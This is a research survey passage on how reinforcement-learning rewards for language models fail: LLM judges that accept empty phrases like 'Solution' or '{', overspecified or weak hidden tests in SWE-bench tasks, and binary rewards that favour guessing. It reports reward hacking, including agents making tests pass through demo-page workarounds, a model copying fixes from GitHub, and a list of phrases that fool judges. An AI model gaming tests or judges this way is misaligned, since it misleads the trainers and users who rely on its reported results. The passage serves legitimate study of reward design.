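False-positive rates can also rise because the judge changes. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) had a model grade its own responses against checklists. The model became a more lenient judge as it trained, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

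### Judges that accept empty phrases

A judge can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it has the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them.

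They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", on five sets of questions. None of these responses answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The last column of the table shows agreement with human graders on ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one phrase on one dataset | Agreement with humans |
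|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier, trained as a judge | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Su and colleagues' small judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

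Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. Tests on ordinary responses could not have revealed this difference because those responses contain answers.

Hiding the question from the judge cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder ones. This may be because a judge that can read the question treats "Solution" as the start of a solution and fills in the rest itself. The fix does not suit every subject. A judge often needs the question to interpret a free-form answer, and on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

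Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with low false-positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

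Zhao, Liu and colleagues fixed this fault by training a judge on examples of it. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled each one as incorrect, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train Su and colleagues' judge. The new examples did not include any of the ten test phrases, so the near-zero rates in the table show that the judge also learned to reject phrases similar to those it was trained on.

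Gupta and Joshi point out that this repair had not been tested in reinforcement learning, where a policy can find new phrases. In a reinforcement learning experiment they describe, fine-tuning a judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search found phrases that the repaired judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

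A list of phrases that fool a judge does not show which of them a policy will learn to use. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that a small DeepSeek model was easy to fool in tests, but the policy they trained against it did not exploit it. Exploitation did occur with a more accurate judge made by fine-tuning the same model.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases with a quantity they call *exposure*. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

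exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

The propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts the pattern alone. In one run with 256 responses per step, the starting policy wrote only "{" in 2.5% of responses and only "Thought process:" in 0.7%. The judge accepted them 69% and 86% of the time, which gives exposures of 4.3 and 1.5 accepted responses per step. The policy exploited "{" first, although the judge was more likely to accept "Thought process:".

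Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied 14 kinds of empty response to problems with whole-number answers. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote these naturally (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty responses. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. This let them vary how often the policy wrote each kind without changing the judge's false-positive rate for it.

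Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained 36 policies for 300 steps each, with seven different judges as the only source of reward. Twenty-four runs paired four of the judges with hard and easy problems, nine used the other three judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted patterns. A rule-based checker that gave no reward tracked whether answers were correct. They counted a pattern as exploited if the rate of wrong responses that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

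The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, identified the first pattern the policy exploited. It also includes ten other runs, six with only two planted patterns and four in which a rule blocked one pattern.

| Runs with exploitation | Highest exposure | Highest false-positive rate | Highest propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
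| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the pattern the policy exploited first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The extra runs are a less neutral comparison, because Lyu, Zhao and Qin chose cases where exposure and one of the other measures gave different predictions. But they recorded their predictions before training, so the ones based on exposure could also have been wrong.

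Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, a pattern usually took over after the judge had accepted it a few hundred times, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time this took. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over. That threshold is specific to this batch size and learning rate, and may be very different in other settings.

The false-positive rate alone still predicts fairly well which patterns get exploited. A randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses predicted exploitation worse than chance, at 37.9% on the same measure.

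In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' comparison of two judges, the one that was more accurate on ordinary responses was also easier to exploit. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its base model was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in one run of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted the response "{" on 63% of problems, and the base model on 13%. Fine-tuning may not be the whole cause, because only the fine-tuned judge could read the question, and showing judges the question made them easier to fool in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' tests.

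Lyu, Zhao and Qin blocked the pattern with the highest exposure in two runs, but the policy moved to another pattern and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure predicts such later changes poorly because it describes only the starting policy. In six runs, the policy later began exploiting a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate than the first.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

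The exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. The judges accepted 14.7% of the empty responses in both groups, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

Part of the reason is the way group-relative training computes advantages. If a share q of eight responses earns a reward of 1, each of those responses is 1 − q above the group average. The standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), and dividing by it gives an advantage of

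√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

In a group of eight, a response that earns the only reward gets an advantage of 2.47. If six responses earn a reward, each gets 0.54. On a hard problem, where honest attempts usually fail, an accepted "{" may well be the only rewarded response, and the update then strengthens it more than four times as much as it would if six responses were rewarded.

Most of this difference comes from subtracting the average. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the two advantages would be 0.875 and 0.25, a ratio of 3.5 instead of 4.6. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, would reduce the amplification but not remove it. In the actual runs, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

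The judge rejects some attempts at an exploit, so a pattern's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. At a 60% acceptance rate, "{" earns more reward on average than honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time, but less than those that succeed 65% of the time. This also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the pattern with the highest exposure 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary responses 26% of the time, so the policy had little to gain from using the pattern.

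The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. The larger limitation is that Lyu, Zhao and Qin planted the patterns. In the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the three runs without them had no exploitation. Planting only two patterns, in 3.0–3.8% of the examples, was enough to produce exploitation. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of one small policy. A larger policy might find patterns outside the 14, or produce patterns without planting, as the policy in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' collapsed run seems to have done.

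### What knowing the answer protects against

A judge without the reference has to solve the problem before it can grade a response, and a confident wrong solution may convince it. The reference removes much of this difficulty. Lyu, Zhao and Qin measured the accuracy of six judges on the policy's ordinary answers. The judges scored between 93% and 99%, and five of them were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. A policy therefore gains little by making a wrong number look plausible.

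The protection a reference answer provides depends on the judge comparing two answers, so a judge may still approve a response that contains no answer. Newer judges can have the same weakness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted almost none of the 14 patterns but approved "{" on 84.7% of problems. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. xVerify-0.5B, a small judge built for grading, stayed below 0.4%, and no policy exploited it.

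A common compromise is to apply a matching rule first and ask a judge only about the responses it rejects. This recovers correct answers in unusual forms, and Gupta and Joshi report gains of two to three percentage points. The judge still sees empty responses, because the rule rejects them. A program that requires a final answer before the judge sees the response would stop many of the known patterns. Xiao and colleagues' experiments did not test whether their reward resists these patterns, but it may, because an empty answer can't earn more than the highest probability that any of the 16 solutions gives to the reference.

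Before a run, trainers can estimate how vulnerable the reward is to the judge's errors by sampling responses from the policy and checking the ones the judge accepts. Because the policy changes during training, they also need a second grader whose verdicts do not affect the reward. If the reward rises while the second grader's score falls, the policy has probably found a flaw in the judge.

Even a perfect comparison is limited by the reference. Hidden tests can reject correct code, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the policy knew. Measuring f and g against the same reference would reveal neither problem, because the verdict agrees with the reference in both cases.

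## Hidden tests that check what the task never said

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project's files, runs commands and edits the code to complete a task. Trainers check its work with tests, which are short programs that call the changed code and check what it does. Comparing the work with a reference answer is of little use, because two correct fixes for the same bug can look completely different. The tests usually come from whoever fixed the bug, and the agent cannot see them. Some check details that nobody could work out from the task description.

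### How a bug fix becomes a grader

Most of these tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. A user reports a problem in an *issue*. A programmer later submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that often contains both a fix and new tests for it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how to turn this record into training data. A program separates the fix from the tests and restores the project to its state before the fix. The agent receives the issue and the old code, and writes its own fix. The grader runs the tests on the resulting code. The reward is 1 if both the new tests and the tests of existing behaviour pass, and 0 otherwise.

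Before accepting a task, the trainer checks that the new tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this proves little, because a different correct fix might still fail the tests and a wrong one might pass.

Hiding the tests keeps an agent from reading them and writing code that works only on the tested inputs. An automated review of the Qwen Team's training runs found signs of overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts. Hiding the tests also makes the task more like ordinary work, where a user describes a problem but rarely supplies a test for it.

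### A widget that had to return "0-0-0"

The task django-16667 comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task is to fix an issue in which a form widget for choosing dates crashes when a request contains an extremely large year, month or day. The hidden test passes only if the widget returns exactly the text "0-0-0" for such input, a requirement that is not in the issue. The widget already returned the submitted values for other invalid dates, so a programmer could reasonably make it do the same here, which would stop the crash but earn a reward of 0.

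Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call such tests *overspecified*. They imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. If any reasonable, correct fix from these developers would fail, the tests are overspecified. A four-point scale measures how badly:

- 1: the tests check the behaviour that the task describes.
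- 2: they add only what a careful reader would infer.
- 3: they insist on one of several valid choices, such as the exact wording of an error message.
- 4: they check how the programmer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each task from its description and tests alone. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models gave it at least 3. They tested this method on 206 tasks they had held out while developing the prompt. It flagged 89% of the 112 tasks that human auditors had found overspecified, and 4% of the 94 that appeared to be fine. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of those 94. All 206 tasks were clear cases, so the method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

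The judges then scored two widely used benchmarks, flagging 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks generally require larger changes. On Verified, the 30 highest-scoring agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The gap was more than 50 percentage points even among tasks that human reviewers had rated as similarly difficult.

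A low success rate does not prove that the rejected patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks. Each loosened test still had to fail on the old code, pass with the original fix, and accept the patches that had passed before. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the new tests, and 61% passed.

Loosening even a fair test lets more patches through, so they also tried it on tasks that neither judge had flagged.

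| Tasks | Instruction to the model | Failed patches | Share that passed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | Loosen what the judges identified | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged by both judges | Loosen only if necessary, without the judges' findings | 2,186 | 49% |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen one requirement regardless | 417 | 29% |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen only if necessary | 417 | 0% |

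Most of the patches behind the 29% came from five tasks. In four of these, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests had accepted incomplete fixes. Some of the 61% are probably incomplete too. The 0% is also less independent than it looks, because the model that did not loosen those tests was one of the judges that had passed them.

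### OpenAI's audits

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be free of this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-checked subset of an older benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task did not mention. The other 5.1% had other faults.

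In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The name appears nowhere in the description, so a fix without a function of that name fails before the tests check anything. In another task, the original change fixed three separate issues. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. That 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

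OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task by running its code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Both figures include tasks with misleading descriptions or tests that are too weak, so they are not directly comparable with Aggarwal and Hu's 35%.

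By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, although OpenAI considered only about 70% of them sound. Weak tests explain some of this, because they are easy to pass. Some agents also found the answers online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

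### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Weak tests have the opposite fault of accepting patches that do not work. One Django task is to change how the software passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only text passwords, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) used language models to find such gaps. The models wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. They also wrote plausible but wrong patches, then tests to catch them. If a new test rejected a patch equivalent to the original fix, a model loosened the test. This process strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

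Overspecified tests lower an agent's score, while weak tests raise it. Counting every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise an agent's score by up to 12 points, while Yu and colleagues' tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. Because these errors can offset each other, a benchmark could give roughly the right score while misjudging many patches. An accurate overall score would not help in training, because the policy learns from the verdict on each patch.

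### What an overspecified test rewards

When the reward comes from hidden tests, the policy gradient correctly raises the expected number of passes. But if a test is overspecified, passing it requires reproducing a choice that a maintainer made.

Suppose 70% of a policy's patches for the date widget return the submitted values, 20% still crash, and 10% return "0-0-0". The average reward is 0.1, so a patch that returns "0-0-0" has an advantage of +0.9, and every other patch has −0.1, whether it works or still crashes. Because the policy writes the working fix 3.5 times as often as a patch that crashes, the working fix receives 3.5 times as much total downward pressure.

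Zhang and colleagues recorded a case of this while training a model. The task was to make the data-analysis library pandas warn users that it would stop supporting a certain kind of input. The issue did not give the text of the warning, but the hidden test required the original wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, and the two that passed had reproduced the original sentence. Four others failed only because of their wording. Training on this group therefore favoured the original wording over other warnings that also met the request.

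If the tests rejected valid fixes at a constant rate, the gradient would only shrink, but here the rejections depend on which valid fix the policy chose. More data would not necessarily help. In the calendar example, the policy could learn which date most users meant, but nobody who reported the crash had asked for "0-0-0", so even guessing perfectly what the test expects would not serve the user any better.

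Arbitrary choices differ from project to project, so some of these pushes should cancel out over many tasks. Habits that help pass many overspecified tests would remain, such as imitating a project's usual wording, recalling its later versions, or adding features nobody requested. Some of these habits are useful. Good programmers follow a project's conventions, so Zhang and colleagues did not count a requirement as a fault if the agent could infer it from the existing code. Adding unrequested features is harder to defend. In another of their tasks, 30 of 40 attempts did what was requested in the issue but received no reward, and the only rewarded attempt went beyond the request.

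### Agents that reason about the tests

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter, which the task did not explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It had probably learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes. This shows that a model can use memory to meet an unstated requirement, but not that it learned to do so from training on hidden tests.

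In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what agents build when they can check their progress against a hidden test suite. They asked two commercial agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests and see the names of those that failed, but could not read the tests' code. The tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

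The 11 runs that used the tests passed 221 or 222 of them. But in seven of those runs, at least one of four main features worked only because the agent had built it into the demonstration page, while the library's version was missing or unused. In one of the seven, disabling the library's code for resizing columns left all 29 resizing tests passing. One agent had planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe." The six runs without access to the tests passed only 148 to 189, but all produced genuine libraries.

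A correct library with a working demonstration would have passed all of these tests, so they were not overspecified. However, they did not check whether the demonstration used the library. The experiment used agents that had already been trained, so it does not show whether training caused this behaviour.

The Qwen Team's automated review provides a little evidence from training. It labelled 8.8% of training attempts "evaluator-aware patching". These attempts passed the tests 56.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so there was no sign that the behaviour raised the pass rate. But agents may resort to it more often on difficult tasks, which would hide a benefit.

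### Evidence from training

The benchmark audits by Aggarwal and Hu, OpenAI, and Yu and colleagues show that tests grade patches incorrectly, but not what a policy learns from those errors. Three studies from 2026 trained models on tasks of differing quality.

Zhang and colleagues had two language models assess every check in the new tests of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. When either model suspected that a check was too strict, AI agents wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a fix the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without knowing the verdicts and agreed that 33 tested something the task left open.

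They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets were equally difficult for the untrained model. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks that shared no projects with the training data.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro, revised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
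| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without those the model never solved | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with stronger tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Auditing the tasks added 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. On each benchmark, the gains of individual runs overlapped between audited and original tasks, but averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of overspecification, because the audit replaced many tasks and only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a corrected description.

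The third row shows the result of a common shortcut, dropping tasks that the model never solves. In the original set, 74% of these tasks had an overspecified test, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. But a group of attempts that all earn 0 gives no training signal, so the never-solved tasks mostly wasted computation. The shortcut keeps the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the groups that did affect the policy.

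Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 tasks that had passed an audit and another on 7,500 that had failed it. The copy trained on the sound tasks did better at every comparison point. The contrast is extreme, since an ordinary collection contains both kinds of task. *The Verification Horizon* describes a similar filter, which improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

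The evidence on whether strengthening weak tests improves training is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained on the same 4,889 tasks with the original tests and with stronger ones. The model trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the model trained with the original tests reached at most 55.5% after 350. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable benefit from stronger tests. Their stronger tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, whereas Liu and colleagues had chosen tasks whose tests they knew were weak. Most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons are single runs, so the size of their gain is uncertain.

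None of these studies trained on the same tasks with and without the missing requirement in the description. That experiment would show how much harm overspecified tests do on their own.

### State the requirement, relax the test or drop the task

Adding the missing requirement to the task description gives the policy the information the grader already has. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the untrained model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one case, adding one sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

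It is often difficult to add the missing requirements to a task description without giving away the solution. Only 184 of Zhang and colleagues' 588 attempted repairs passed their checks. For SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues required a description to state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original fix achieves it. They added missing requirements to 119 tasks. One test, for example, expected an app's name without the ending ".app", so the new description said to remove it. They dropped another 22 tasks with unstated requirements because stating them would have revealed the fix. To check corrected descriptions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix wrote a solution from the new text, which had to pass the hidden tests.

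A policy trained only on complete descriptions gets no practice with vague ones, where it would have to make a sensible choice or ask. Relaxing the test preserves that practice and rewards any valid choice, but the new test may also accept bad ones. In one issue, the code checker pylint was supposed to follow a standard that puts its data in `~/.local/share/pylint`, but the hidden test required a different folder. None of the top 30 agents passed. Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed test accepted all 30 agents' patches, but it would also have accepted `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones, so a carelessly relaxed test could be worse than the original.

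Language models are still poor at writing tests that avoid both faults. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked them to write tests for 619 tasks and ran those tests on correct and incorrect patches. The best system's tests failed on the old code and passed with the original fix on 59.3% of tasks, but they also met the standards for accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones on only 9.2% of tasks. Relaxing a single check should be easier than writing a whole set of tests.

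Dropping the task is the simplest remedy and cannot introduce a new grading error. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) flags tasks with suspected faults so that trainers can leave them out. But dropping tasks can lose a lot of data. In their audit, Liu and colleagues rejected 10,361 of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks, although they later recovered almost half of the rejected tasks by strengthening weak tests.

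Finding the faulty tasks is cheap by comparison. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges cost about seven cents per task, and Zhang and colleagues' full audit cost at least $1.30. Reading alone is usually enough, since the two models' initial ratings matched the final verdict on 91% and 95% of tasks.

The best remedy depends on what the test checks. If it checks behaviour that a user might want, such as removing ".app" from a name, the trainer can state the requirement in the task. If it accepts only one of several equally good wordings, as in the pandas example, relaxing the test makes more sense. If it checks for a private function that a good fix doesn't need, the trainer may have to drop the task.

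## Factual questions graded against a truth the model does not know

A test that requires "0-0-0" is a faulty grader, but training on factual questions can go wrong even when the grader has the right answer and marks every response correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, training favours a confident guess over "I don't know", however poor the guess.

### Why guessing always pays

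For example, a model is asked what year a little-known bridge opened. It considers four years possible and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In this example the probabilities are accurate, so over many such questions the model's first choice is right 40% of the time. The grader has the correct year.

Naming the first year earns 0.4 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the best policy always names the first year and is wrong 60% of the time. The problem is the reward, which gives a false statement the same value as an admission of ignorance. The gradient is still unbiased, as it is for any hidden fact that a grader looks up.

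If a correct answer earns 1 and both abstentions and wrong answers earn 0, an abstention can never score above the group average in group-relative training. Suppose four of eight responses name the same year and four abstain. If the year is right, each guess scores 0.5 above the average and each abstention 0.5 below it. If the year is wrong, all eight responses earn 0 and the group gives no training signal. *TruthRL* (2025) reports experiments in which this kind of reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero.

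Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring explains why models keep producing confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little evidence cannot work them out. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

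Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers choose between models using benchmarks that mostly give no credit for this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded responses only as right or wrong, while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know". Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, but the arithmetic is the same when the score is a training reward.

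### A penalty for errors

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer that has probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The table applies the rule to the bridge question, where p is 0.4.

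| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of the best guess | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Guess |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. No single threshold suits every use, because a wrong answer in a pub quiz does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. Stating the threshold lets the same model guess in the quiz and abstain on the load limit.

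A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges its two answers inconsistent. Four leading models of late 2025 answered the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark with and without the safeguard. The error rates below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty.

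| Model | Correct, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard removed far more errors than correct answers, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

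Stating the rule did not make the models follow it well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach asks the model to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

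C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Naming the first year for the bridge with a confidence of 1 earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. Stating 0.4 instead earns 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16, which is the most the model can get. The second year earns at most 0.09. In general, an answer with an honest confidence of p earns p² on average, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating the true probability. The reward pays a model for voicing doubt, whereas a self-distillation teacher that has read the answer tends to discourage it.

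Both terms are necessary. With the squared error alone, the first year would score at most −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score causes the same problem, because the first year would then score 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, still less than the deliberate error. A larger weight on correctness would fix this example, but no fixed weight works for every question, because the logarithmic penalty exceeds the expected reward for correctness when the chance of success is small enough.

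Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They kept both, one or neither of these paragraphs, so the model often lacked evidence for an answer that was available to the grader. They trained separate models on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
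|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The better calibration had little effect on accuracy. Most of the calibration gain came from the reward, since prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers. In mathematics, a separately trained classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did.

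### One model for every threshold

With RLCR, another program has to turn the stated confidence into a decision to answer or abstain. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) train the model to make that decision itself. Each training prompt states a threshold t, and the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t). An earlier attempt at this failed because the model abstained equally often at every threshold.

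He and colleagues trace the failure to how group-relative training divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight responses are wrong and four abstain, a penalty of 1 puts the errors 0.5 below the group average and the abstentions 0.5 above it. A penalty of 9 makes these distances 4.5. After the division, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and few groups contained all three.

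Omitting the division restores the signal but lets the largest penalties dominate training. The method, called RLEC, therefore multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. As b rises, the penalty at t = 0.9 shrinks from 9 to 0.9. The factor scales every reward at a threshold equally, so abstaining remains the better choice for the same questions.

As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained more often, from about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90% requested.

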